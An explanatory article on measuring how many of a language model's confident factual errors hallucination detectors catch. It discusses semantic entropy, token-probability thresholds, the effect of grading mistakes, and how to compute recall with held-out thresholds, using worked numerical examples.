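# Measuring how many of a language model's confident errors each detection method catches

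## Why confident errors need a measurement of their own

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It answers factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, so researchers have built many detectors to flag wrong answers, usually called hallucinations. Most of these detectors measure uncertainty by checking whether the answer changes when the question is asked again or whether the model gave it a low probability.

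A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time, or gives a wrong answer with near-certain probability. Such an answer is a *confident error*, provided the evaluator defines "the same every time" or "near-certain" beforehand. Confident errors are worse to miss than other errors because "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1987" gives the reader a reason to check, while a wrong answer stated flatly does not, as Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*

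### From a question to a flag

Researchers study error detection mostly on question answering, where short factual answers are easy to grade. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard set-up. The evaluator starts with a list of questions, each with a reference answer, and records the model's greedy answer to each one, which the model produces by taking the most probable token at every step. This answer stands in for the model's best attempt. A grader, often another language model, compares it with the reference and labels it right or wrong. The detector then receives the question and the model's answer, without the reference, and returns a number that should be higher for wrong answers. It flags every answer that scores above a set threshold.

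Detectors differ in where that number comes from.

### Token probability and semantic entropy

The confidence score that takes the least compute uses probabilities the model already produces. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so evaluators often take the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. This is the *sequence probability*, and a low value marks an answer as suspect.

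Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) pointed out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that token probabilities used this way mix doubt about what to say with doubt about how to word it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of these three answers, a standard measure of spread (−Σ p ln p), is 0.94 nats. Merging the two answers that mean Paris lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects how uncertain the model is about the answer.

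Entropy over meanings is called *semantic entropy*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made it the best-known uncertainty detector in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sampled ten answers to each question with the model's randomness switched on, then grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, which they used GPT-3.5 to judge. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the samples, so the method needs only the model's text. This version performed about as well as the full one. The grouping sometimes goes wrong. For a question about when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, one model gave "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. These were put in different groups, so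 the method treated a correct answer as suspect.

Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If five samples split three to two between these answers, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67 nats. This is close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups, so a sensible threshold would flag the question.

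If all five samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia, they form one group with a share of 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. But five samples that all say Canberra also give 0. Zero is the lowest possible score, so any threshold low enough to flag Sydney flags every other answer too. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) based their argument in *Semantic Energy* on a pair of questions like this. When they kept only the questions on which all samples agreed, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers against right ones exactly as well as guessing, for both models and both datasets. In some datasets, nearly half of those unanimous answers were wrong.

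Because a model may repeat an answer while giving its tokens only modest probability, token probabilities can break some of these ties, but not all. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers on which every sample agreed and scored them with a measure built from token probabilities. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these answers scored as less uncertain than the median right answer. Errors with full agreement and high token probability pass both checks, so an uncertainty detector ranks them among the model's safest answers.

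### Arbitrary and systematic errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *arbitrary* errors, which they call confabulations: wrong answers that change with something irrelevant, such as the random seed. They deliberately excluded *systematic* errors: answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a misconception, false statements that a model makes in pursuit of a reward, and recurring failures of reasoning or generalization. They think these errors have different causes despite similar symptoms, and need separate handling.

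The logic of sampling explains the restriction. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that if a model knows the answer, it will give that answer consistently. If so, a model whose answers vary does not know the answer. Anyone who accepts an answer because its entropy is low also assumes that a model whose answers are consistent does know it, which does not follow.

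Misconceptions are the obvious place to test the assumption. *The Confidence Manifold*, a 2026 paper, applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, using five samples per question. It reports an average entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small compared with the spread within each group, and the detector did only a little better than guessing.

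Low entropy can also arise without any misconception. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, may vary their answers little even when they are uncertain, according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026). An arbitrary error can then look systematic because it recurs across samples. A model may also give a confident wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly under direct prompts, then changed the prompt without changing the question's meaning. Some of the resulting wrong answers came with high certainty.

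The terms in this literature are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean a wrong answer that no rewording, changed instruction or different sampling setting turns into a right answer or an admission of doubt, which is nearly the reverse of what Farquhar and colleagues meant. The wrong answers can differ from one wording to the next, so this is not quite the same as an answer that repeats. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) crosses agreement among samples with token probability and names each of the four combinations.

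| Work | Errors that vary, or give way to rewording | Errors that persist |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Confabulation | Systematic error, set aside |
| Tan and colleagues | Inconsistent error | Self-consistent error |
| Kim and colleagues | Semantic illusion | Confabulation |
| Chauhan | Drift (high token probability), Confabulation (low) | Entrenched (high token probability), Knotted (low) |

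Tan and colleagues use the strictest term for errors that repeat, *self-consistent error*, which means a wrong answer that every sampled answer agrees with in meaning. They drew fifteen samples per question to check for this agreement.

### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

*Recall* is the share of the errors in question that a detector flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that it flags. Neither means much without the other, since a detector that flags every answer has perfect recall.

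In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and 50 of those errors are confident. A detector flags 140 of the other 150 errors, 5 of the 50 confident ones, and 80 of the 800 correct answers. Its recall is 72.5% over all errors (145 of 200) but only 10% on the confident errors. Its false-alarm rate is also 10%, so on confident errors it does no better than flagging one answer in ten at random.

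Most papers report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of either number. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random error as more suspect than a random right answer, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but an operator has to run the detector at one threshold, with reviewers who have limited time to check its flags, and AUROC doesn't show how well the detector works there. Pawar and colleagues therefore also report recall at fixed false-alarm rates between 1% and 15%.

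AUROC also averages over errors, so a common, easy kind of error can swamp a rarer, hard one. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. On a test set where one error in five is self-consistent, those two figures would blend into roughly 0.80, and a reader who saw only the 0.80 could not guess at the 0.46. (A value below 0.5 is no accident. A self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy, so if the same samples supply both the label and the score, a right answer can tie with it or look more suspect, but never less.)

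The main result for semantic entropy is an average of this sort. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model, against about 0.69 to 0.70 for three alternatives, with systematic errors included. They reasonably call their results a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors, but the figure is not a bound on how well it detects systematic ones. It also may not carry over to newer models. Pawar and colleagues got between 0.48 and 0.62 from standard semantic entropy with GPT-5.4 on seven benchmarks. Their questions and their way of grouping answers differ from those in the 2024 study, so the model alone may not explain the drop.

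An average score can also overstate how well a detector catches confident errors if the evaluator counts "I don't know" as an error. Kim and colleagues ran seven uncertainty-based detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and in one condition they labeled each error using prompts that invited the model to admit ignorance. The detectors missed 31% of the openly unsure answers and 50% of the errors that persisted despite the invitation. Detectors differed widely, and the gap depended on the invitation. Without it, they missed persistent errors about as often as errors that a rewording could fix. Still, a detector can evidently get part of its score from answers that already express uncertainty. Kim and colleagues also surveyed researchers who had written papers on hallucination. Of the 24 who answered, 23 said that research should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and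 4 said that their own work had done so.

### Where another signal might come from

A confident error leaves the samples in agreement, but other evidence may still give it away. Detection methods fall into six families:

- Output signals use only what the model emits, that is, token probabilities and the agreement among samples, semantic entropy included.
- Probes are small classifiers that an evaluator trains on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers behind each token, to predict whether an answer is wrong.
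- Self-questioning puts the answer back to the same model and asks whether it is right; the usual score, from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), is the probability that the model gives to "True".
- Relation tests change the question or answer in a way whose effect on a correct answer is known, as in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025), where a synonymous version of a right answer should pass as factual and an antonymous version should fail.
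- Retrieval verification searches for outside evidence and judges the answer against it, which, as Kossen and colleagues note, does not require good uncertainty estimates from the model but can add considerable cost and delay.
- Second models check the answer with a different network, in the hope that it does not share the error.

Some evidence supports that last hope. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Chauhan goes further and argues that, among output signals and judge models, only an independently trained judge can catch an error when the model's answers all agree and have high token probability. But judges make confident errors too. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested two GPT-6 models as judges and found that their mistakes were most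 frequent in the highest band of confidence.

An evaluator cannot tell from an overall AUROC which of these methods is worth the resources it requires. The evaluator has to isolate the confident errors, which uncertainty misses, and measure how many of them each method catches and how many right answers it also flags.

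## Choosing the rule that makes an error count as confident

To isolate confident errors, an evaluator needs a rule for sorting answers into confident and not confident. The rule has to work on right answers as well as wrong ones, because a detection method's false-alarm rate should be measured on right answers that look equally confident. Researchers have used at least five such rules, which sound alike but select different answers. Some of the choices involved can change the number of errors counted as confident by a factor of three.

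### Agreement among samples

Full agreement is the strictest of the sampling rules. Tan and colleagues took the model's greedy answer and fifteen more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. (Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At 0 the model produces its greedy answer, and at 1 it draws tokens with exactly the probabilities it assigned to them.) If g is the greedy answer, s₁ to s₁₅ are the samples and ≡ stands for "means the same as", the rule is

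g ≡ s₁ ≡ s₂ ≡ … ≡ s₁₅

and a wrong g that passes is a self-consistent error. A small language-inference model tests the answers for mutual entailment. Tan and colleagues removed refusals beforehand. They applied the rule only to wrong answers, so they did not count how many right answers would have passed it.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, settled for a majority among three samples. They put two answers in the same group if the words they share make up half or more of all the words in either. If the largest group holds m of the K samples, the plurality fraction is

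θ = m / K

and the answer counts as confident if θ is above 1/2. With three samples, that means two have to match. There is no greedy answer in this scheme: a question counts as an error when none of the three samples contains the reference answer. Dream, one of the models they tested, named Hollywood once and Los Angeles twice as the city where the Oscar statuettes are made (the reference answer is Chicago). That is a confident error by plurality, with θ = 0.67, but full agreement would exclude it.

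The plurality rule, which requires at least two of three samples to match, is much looser than requiring all fifteen samples to match. If a model gives one particular wrong answer in 90% of draws and scatters the rest among other answers, at least two of three samples will give that wrong answer 97% of the time, but all fifteen will do so only 21% of the time. For a wrong answer that comes up in 70% of draws, the figures are 78% and 0.5%. The plurality rule therefore counts many errors as confident even when the model's answers vary a good deal from draw to draw, while full agreement over fifteen samples counts few errors that come up in less than about 90% of draws.

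### Token probability

Sampling takes several extra answers per question. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used only the greedy answer and its token probabilities. For a question x and an answer with T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the sequence probability is

p̄ = exp[ (1/T) · Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

which is the geometric mean again, written with logarithms. An answer counts as confident if p̄ is at least 0.95. The bar is high for each token but lower for the answer as a whole, since three tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.86.

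Chauhan's grid uses both kinds of evidence. Each answer gets a consistency score b, from five samples at temperature 1.0, and a token-confidence score w. Two thresholds, τ_b and τ_w, cut the plane into four cells:

| | w below τ_w | w at or above τ_w |
|---|---|---|
| b at or above τ_b | Knotted | Entrenched |
| b below τ_b | Confabulation | Drift |

The grid is useful because it separates errors that one of the two low-compute signals would still catch (Knotted and Drift) from errors that neither would (Entrenched). Its thresholds need some care, though. Chauhan sets each one to maximize Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. This requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the boundary of "confident" depends on the errors in the data set.

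The scores behind the axes also change between data sets, because Chauhan picks the score of each kind with the highest AUROC on each data set. In seven of the twelve combinations of model and data set, the chosen "token-confidence" score is the usual self-questioning score, the probability of "True". In those seven, an Entrenched answer is one that the model repeats and then endorses. It is reasonable to call such answers confident, but an evaluator who then tested self-questioning on them would be using answers selected because they had already passed it.

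### Errors on questions the model can answer

The fifth rule adds a condition about knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, wanted to rule out the ordinary explanation for a confident error, which is that the model has simply learned something false. They call what remains CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". An answer qualifies if it passes three checks:

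1. The model knows the answer. Given a plain prompt with three worked examples, its greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 all match the reference exactly.
2. The model gets the question wrong when the same question comes in a different wrapping. In one version a child asks for help with a school project, and in another two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test, in a text with deliberate spelling mistakes.
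3. The model's certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold T*.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure C they chose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes when it treats certain answers as right and uncertain ones as wrong:

T* = the value of t that minimizes (number of wrong answers with C > t) + (number of right answers with C < t)

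They computed the sum on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With n of each, the sum equals n(1 − J), so the threshold that minimizes it also maximizes Youden's J, which makes it the same kind of threshold as Chauhan's. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it. With the natural mix, in which right answers far outnumber wrong ones, the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as confident.

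A fitted threshold can fall at a probability that few readers would call certain. For the base version of Mistral-7B, it was about 0.5 on first-token probability, and one of the printed examples of a high-certainty error, from the base Gemma model, has a first-token probability of 0.31. Huang and colleagues would have required 0.95. The shares of "high-certainty" errors reported in two papers may therefore not be comparable.

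The known-answer condition also excludes consistent misconceptions, the errors that worry people most. If a model says under every wording that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it fails the first check, so its error is not CHOKE. With the same prompt, a model cannot both meet the known-answer condition and make a self-consistent error on a question. CHOKE is useful for studying why models err, because the right answer is demonstrably available to the model. But someone measuring what a detector misses has little reason to leave out misconceptions.

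### How far the choice moves the count

Even within one rule, details that a paper may mention only in an appendix can matter a great deal. Darshan and colleagues recomputed their plurality labels with mutual entailment in place of shared words and changed nothing else about the rule. The share of errors that counted as repeated fell in every case:

| Model | TriviaQA, shared words → entailment | HotpotQA | PopQA |
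|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77.4% → 43.8% | 69.9% → 43.4% | 65.1% → 19.7% |
| Dream 7B | 30.3% → 20.2% | 28.5% → 11.3% | 16.4% → 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.9% → 41.5% | 59.7% → 30.0% | 58.8% → 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% → 41.2% | 62.5% → 37.0% | 65.0% → 56.4% |

(The three data sets are collections of factual questions. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right.)

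Both matching methods make mistakes. Matching by shared words will treat "King Henry the Sixth" and "King Henry the Eighth" as the same answer, because they share three of their five distinct words. Matching by entailment will treat two answers that name the same person as different if one of them adds a date. The true share of repeated errors probably lies between the columns, which for LLaDA on PopQA means between a fifth and two thirds. An evaluator can narrow that range by reading about a hundred pairs of answers and checking which method agrees better with a human's judgment.

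The number of samples affects the labels of individual errors more than the total. For 150 questions, Darshan and colleagues drew eighteen samples from LLaDA instead of three. The labels from three and from eighteen samples agreed on about 79% of the errors. A single draw of three differed from the eighteen-sample plurality fraction by 0.14 on average, while the average over many draws of three differed by 0.009. Three samples may therefore be enough to estimate how common repeated errors are, but they are a poor basis for choosing which errors go into a test set, because about one label in five would change with more sampling.

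Temperature has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 errors with a sequence probability of at least 0.95 from two instruction-tuned models and sampled ten new answers to each question. For Mistral-7B, 82.6% of the errors persisted at a temperature of 0.5, 68.4% at 0.7 and 44.1% at 1.0. The rates for Qwen3-8B were a few points higher at each temperature. When the models stopped repeating an error, they seldom gave the correct answer instead. Even at 1.0, Mistral-7B answered correctly only 12.4% of the time.

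Huang and colleagues describe this persistence as a share of errors in one place and a share of samples in another. The share of errors fits the numbers better. At temperature 1, a three-token answer that only just reaches a sequence probability of 0.95 should be repeated word for word in 86% of draws (0.95³), so 44.1% would be far too low for a share of samples. The chance that all ten draws reproduce the answer is only 21%. High token probability and full agreement therefore overlap less than one might expect, and a test set built with one rule will contain errors that the other would exclude.

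Sequence probability depends on how the model phrases its answer. Suppose a model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in six tokens, with a probability of 0.75 for "The" (it might have begun differently) and 0.99 for each of the others. The geometric mean is 0.945, so the answer fails the rule even though the model was almost certain of Sydney. If it had answered only "Sydney", it would have passed with 0.99.

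Huang and colleagues found that changing the confidence threshold can reverse which of two models has more confident errors. They compared the base version of Mistral-7B with one that had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The tuned model's wrong answers averaged 12.5 tokens, against 3.2 for the base model. At a threshold of 0.95, the tuned model had only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for the base model. At 0.80, the tuned model had 1,473 and the base model had 1,341. The 0.95 results alone would have suggested that fine-tuning made the model much less overconfident.

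Length can also inflate the score. Once a model has written the first piece of a long name, the remaining pieces are nearly certain, whether or not the name is right. A five-token name with 0.80 on the first token and 1.0 on the others has a length-normalized sequence probability of 0.956, so it counts as confident even though the model gave only 0.80 to the token that determined the name. Simhi and colleagues noticed that later tokens are often near-certain regardless of correctness, so they used the probability of the first token after skipping fillers such as "The answer is". Asking the model for only the name removes much of the dilution by filler words but doesn't correct the effect of long names.

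The prompt also affects how many errors count as confident. Huang and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the same questions in the chat format they were trained on and as plain text to complete. Switching to plain text reduced confident errors from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. Simhi and colleagues compared the certain errors from their child prompt with those from their Alice and Bob prompt. When they measured certainty by first-token probability, 18% to 36% of the errors that appeared in at least one set appeared in both. This is more than the 3% to 13% expected by chance, so the errors are not noise, but most of them appeared under only one prompt, which ties them to the prompt rather than the question.

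The rule should match the intended use. A team that already flags answers when samples disagree wants to know which errors get past that check, so it should define confidence by sampling agreement, using the same temperature and number of samples as in production. A team that filters on token probability should define confidence by its own cutoff. Someone comparing detectors for publication should report results under one rule of each kind. In every case, the evaluator should fix the rule before looking at any detector's scores and, if the threshold has to be fitted, fit it on separate questions. It also helps to draw fresh samples for any detector that relies on sampling, so that the same samples are not used both to decide which errors count as confident and to compute the detector's scores.

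### How common confident errors are

Larger models make fewer errors, mostly because they make fewer inconsistent ones, where the wrong answer changes when the question is asked again. Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on science and trivia questions for Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors fell markedly with size, while self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. An uncertainty detector can therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors. If a small model makes 400 errors and a large one makes 200, and 100 are self-consistent in each case, the detector will miss at least a quarter of the small model's errors and at least half of the large one's.

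Training after pretraining appears to affect confident errors more than model size does. Huang and colleagues compared five base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions. Under the 0.95 rule, the base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061. Within each pair, the count rose by a factor of 10 to 35. The tuned models' confident answers were also wrong more often, at 11% to 26% compared with 3% to 4% for the base models.

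Tülu 3, a series of openly documented checkpoints built on Llama 3.1 8B, shows the change stage by stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 258, preference tuning (training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses) to 621, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards to 852. Answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, so length does not explain the increase. Training made the model more confident in general, and confident right answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions. But confident errors grew almost fourteenfold, compared with less than fourfold for confident right answers.

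These figures may be unreliable because the paper's tables contradict one another. Instruction-tuned Mistral-7B has 1,366 confident errors in one table and 1,630 in two others. Qwen3-8B has 1,768 in one and 924 in another, and its increase over the base model is 35 times by the first count and 10 times by the second. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has 38, 23 and 63 confident errors in three tables that all cover the same questions. In one table, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after instruction tuning, while in another it rises on both data sets.

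The direction and rough size of the increase still hold, but it would be unwise to quote the number for any single model. When the tuned models receive questions in their usual chat format, each official pair of base and instruction-tuned models shows at least a tenfold increase, whichever table one uses. When they receive plain text to complete, the increase is 4- to 14-fold for the three pairs that Huang and colleagues tested this way. Simhi and colleagues found the same tendency with different prompts and a different measure. About a fifth of the errors from base Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of those from the instruction-tuned version had 0.9 or more.

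The questions that produce confident errors also differ between models. Darshan and colleagues found 347 questions that LLaDA and Dream both got wrong. Only LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 181 of them, only Dream did on 17, and both did on 67. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, *Edwin Drood*, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Each model under test therefore needs its own list of questions that cause confident errors.

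Chauhan's grid covers larger commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it doesn't show how common confident errors are in them, because its published cell shares count right and wrong answers together. GPT-4o has 66.7% of its answers about popular subjects in the Entrenched cell, but it answered about 70% of the questions in that data set correctly, so many of those Entrenched answers must be right. The shares come closer to describing errors on a set of 500 unanswerable questions, where Chauhan graded roughly nine in ten answers as fabrications and 62% to 72% of answers were Entrenched. Even there, the consistency score for GPT-4o and Gemini had the same value for every answer, so only the grid's other axis separated their answers. When Chauhan refitted the thresholds so that no answer influenced its own label, individual shares moved by up to 12.4 percentage points.

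All of these counts come from open models of at most 72 billion parameters, so they don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. The trends with size and post-training give reason to expect confident errors in those models too, but not enough information to estimate how many. Finding the number for a current model requires counting its confident errors directly.

### Why grading mistakes weigh more here

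Every count above depends on the grader. When it rejects a right answer, a false error enters the data. This matters more among confident answers than elsewhere, for a reason that a small invented test set makes plain. It has 1,000 answers, and the rule for confidence divides them as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident subset | 560 | 90 | 650 |
| Other answers | 140 | 210 | 350 |
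| All answers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 1% of right answers. The confident subset has 560 right answers, so about 6 are marked wrong, making up 6% of the 96 apparent errors there. The other answers include 140 right ones, so one or two are marked wrong, less than 1% of about 211 apparent errors. The grader rejects right answers at the same rate in both groups, but false errors make up a larger share in the confident subset because it has many right answers for every wrong one. If the grader rejects 5% of right answers, 28 of the 118 apparent confident errors are false, nearly a quarter.

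A detector that correctly doesn't flag those 28 answers would be scored as having missed 28 errors. Grading mistakes in the other direction distort the count less, since a grader that accepts 1% of wrong answers removes only about one of the 90.

The real situation is likely worse than this sum, because wrongly rejected answers are not a random sample of right answers. Typically, the answer uses a valid name that is missing from the list of accepted answers. A model that has learned the fact will give that name every time and with high probability, so the right answer is counted as a confident error.

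Measured rates vary widely with the grader. Tan and colleagues graded with Llama 3.1 70B and found one disagreement with human judgment in 300 answers. Huang and colleagues matched answers against lists of alternative names. Two annotators then checked 500 of the resulting confident errors and judged 493 genuine. Darshan and colleagues automatically regraded all of LLaDA's repeated errors and found 4 right answers among 387, 2 among 404 and none among 423. Simhi and colleagues started from exact matching, a much cruder method, then filtered out every case that might have been a synonym, a near-match in spelling or a missing answer. This removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. They describe the filter as very harsh, so not all of those were grading mistakes, but the range gives a rough idea of how many false errors exact matching can produce.

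These checks mostly compare the answer with the reference, so they would miss a reference that is too narrow. Two of the six high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues print as examples have this problem. One question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference is "biodiversity", and the model said "species richness", the term ecologists use for that measure. Another asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model named Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. Both answers differ from what the model said under the plain prompt, which was the subject of that study, but they don't belong in a test of whether a detector catches wrong answers.

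Refusals can also be counted as confident errors. Asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama 3.1 8B replied three times that there are several cathedrals of that name and that it could not determine which was meant. Under the plurality rule this is a repeated error, though it would mislead nobody. Darshan and colleagues counted such cases for two models and found them in at most 2.2% of the questions that both got wrong. The risk is greater on Chauhan's unanswerable questions, because a response counts as right only if it contains a listed phrase such as "I don't know" or "no clear answer". A response that explains in other words why nobody can know counts as a fabrication.

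The remedy takes little time because the confident subset contains few errors. In the invented test set, a person can check all 96 apparent confident errors by hand, using a search engine and not relying on the reference answer, much faster than they could regrade 1,000 answers. The person should not see which answers the detectors flagged. Otherwise, a flag may lead them to mark a doubtful answer wrong, which would inflate the detector's recall.

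## Computing recall on the confident errors

Once the labels are reliable, recall takes only a short calculation. Mistakes usually come from setting the threshold on the wrong set of answers, or from testing a detector on errors chosen using its own signal.

### The procedure

1. Fix the confidence rule and apply it to every answer, right or wrong.
2. Hold out data. Use separate questions to train the detector (if it needs training), to set its threshold and to test it. Keep different wordings of the same question together.
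3. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 10%, and set the threshold so that the detector flags that share of the right answers in the confident subset.
4. Apply the threshold unchanged to the test questions. Report the share of confident errors flagged, with an interval, and the false-alarm rate on the test questions.
5. Report recall on the remaining errors at the same threshold.

The second step is easy to get wrong with public data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes, including some that predict whether a model will refuse a request. Gao checked for overlap and found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set. Excluding them lowered recall only from 72% to 71% at the stricter of two thresholds.

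The third step uses no errors, so an evaluator who has only a few confident errors can keep all of them for the test, provided the detector needs no training.

### A worked example

The invented test set from the discussion of grading has 1,000 answers. The confident subset contains 560 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and the other answers are 140 right and 210 wrong. Suppose a detector, with its threshold set on separate questions, gives these results:

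| | Errors | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Other errors | 210 | 195 | 93% |
| All errors | 300 | 240 | 80% |

The overall recall of 80% is accurate, but it mostly reflects the other errors, because they outnumber the confident ones by more than two to one.

With 90 confident errors, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard choice for proportions) around a recall of 50% runs from about 40% to 60%. With 20 errors it would run from 30% to 70%, and with 400 from 45% to 55%. A test set with only 20 confident errors can show that a detector is useless or excellent, but it can't reliably distinguish most detectors between those extremes.

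The detector also flags 10% of the 560 confident right answers, which is 56 false flags. Its precision in the confident subset is therefore 45%, since 45 of the 101 flagged answers are errors. The unflagged answers are wrong 8% of the time (45 of 549), compared with 14% for all confident answers (90 of 650).

Precision depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues matched each set of errors with an equal number of right answers, which is a sensible way to compare how hard two kinds of error are to detect. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the invented detector would have 83% precision on a balanced set. An operator therefore can't tell from precision on a balanced benchmark how many flags will be worth reading.

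Darshan and colleagues report recall split this way for a detector that combines 36 features, including agreement among samples, to find errors by the diffusion model LLaDA. With a false-alarm rate of at most 30% over all right answers, it caught 66% of the errors on TriviaQA. It caught 58% of the errors that repeated and 92% of the others. These two figures were 63% and 85% on HotpotQA, and 84% and 94% on PopQA. Flagging 30% of answers at random would catch about 30% of the errors, so on TriviaQA the detector does about twice as well as chance on repeated errors, but at a false-alarm rate that few reviewers could tolerate.

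To compare two detectors, the evaluator should run both on the same errors and count the errors that only one of them catches. Suppose one detector catches 45 of the 90 errors and another catches 54, so their confidence intervals overlap. If the second catches everything the first does plus nine more, a sign test on those nine gives p = 0.004. If the first catches 18 that the second misses and the second catches 27 that the first misses, p is about 0.23, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

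### Which right answers set the threshold

Many evaluations set the threshold on all right answers. In the invented set that would mean allowing 70 false flags among 700 right answers. Most detectors find unconfident answers more suspect, whether or not they are right, so those answers use up a disproportionate share of the 70. The detector might then behave like this:

| | Threshold from confident right answers | Threshold from all right answers |
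|---|---|---|
| Confident right answers flagged | 56 of 560 (10%) | 28 of 560 (5%) |
| Other right answers flagged | 56 of 140 (40%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| All right answers flagged | 112 of 700 (16%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Confident errors flagged | 45 of 90 (50%) | 32 of 90 (36%) |
| Other errors flagged | 195 of 210 (93%) | 185 of 210 (88%) |

Both columns describe the same detector, and an evaluator could report either 50% or 36% as its "recall on confident errors at a 10% false-alarm rate". The second threshold also makes detectors harder to compare, because a detector that responds strongly to uncertainty produces most of its false alarms outside the confident subset, while the false alarms of one that doesn't respond to uncertainty are spread evenly.

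The threshold set on confident right answers is better for measuring what a detector adds where uncertainty fails, and for a detector that will run only on answers that have already passed an uncertainty filter. A team that plans to run a single detector on every answer will have to deal with false alarms on all right answers, not just the confident ones, so it should also report results at the threshold set on all right answers.

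The threshold is an estimate, so the false-alarm rate on new answers can exceed the limit. If an evaluator has 100 confident right answers and picks the score that exactly ten of them exceed, the rate on new answers may well be 13% or 14%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes a way to limit this risk, which Gao also uses. The evaluator ranks the scores of the held-out right answers and picks a threshold high enough that, with 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate is within the limit. For a limit of 10% and 100 right answers, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, which only four exceed.

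The same reasoning gives a minimum sample size. The best an evaluator can do with n right answers is to use the highest score among them. That score is too low only if all n answers happen to fall below the true cutoff, and for a 5% limit the probability of this is 0.95ⁿ. In general, for a limit α and a permitted risk δ of exceeding it,

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, a guaranteed threshold requires at least 29 right answers for a 10% limit, 59 for 5%, 99 for 3% and 299 for 1%. A threshold based on so few answers will be very strict and may catch few errors.

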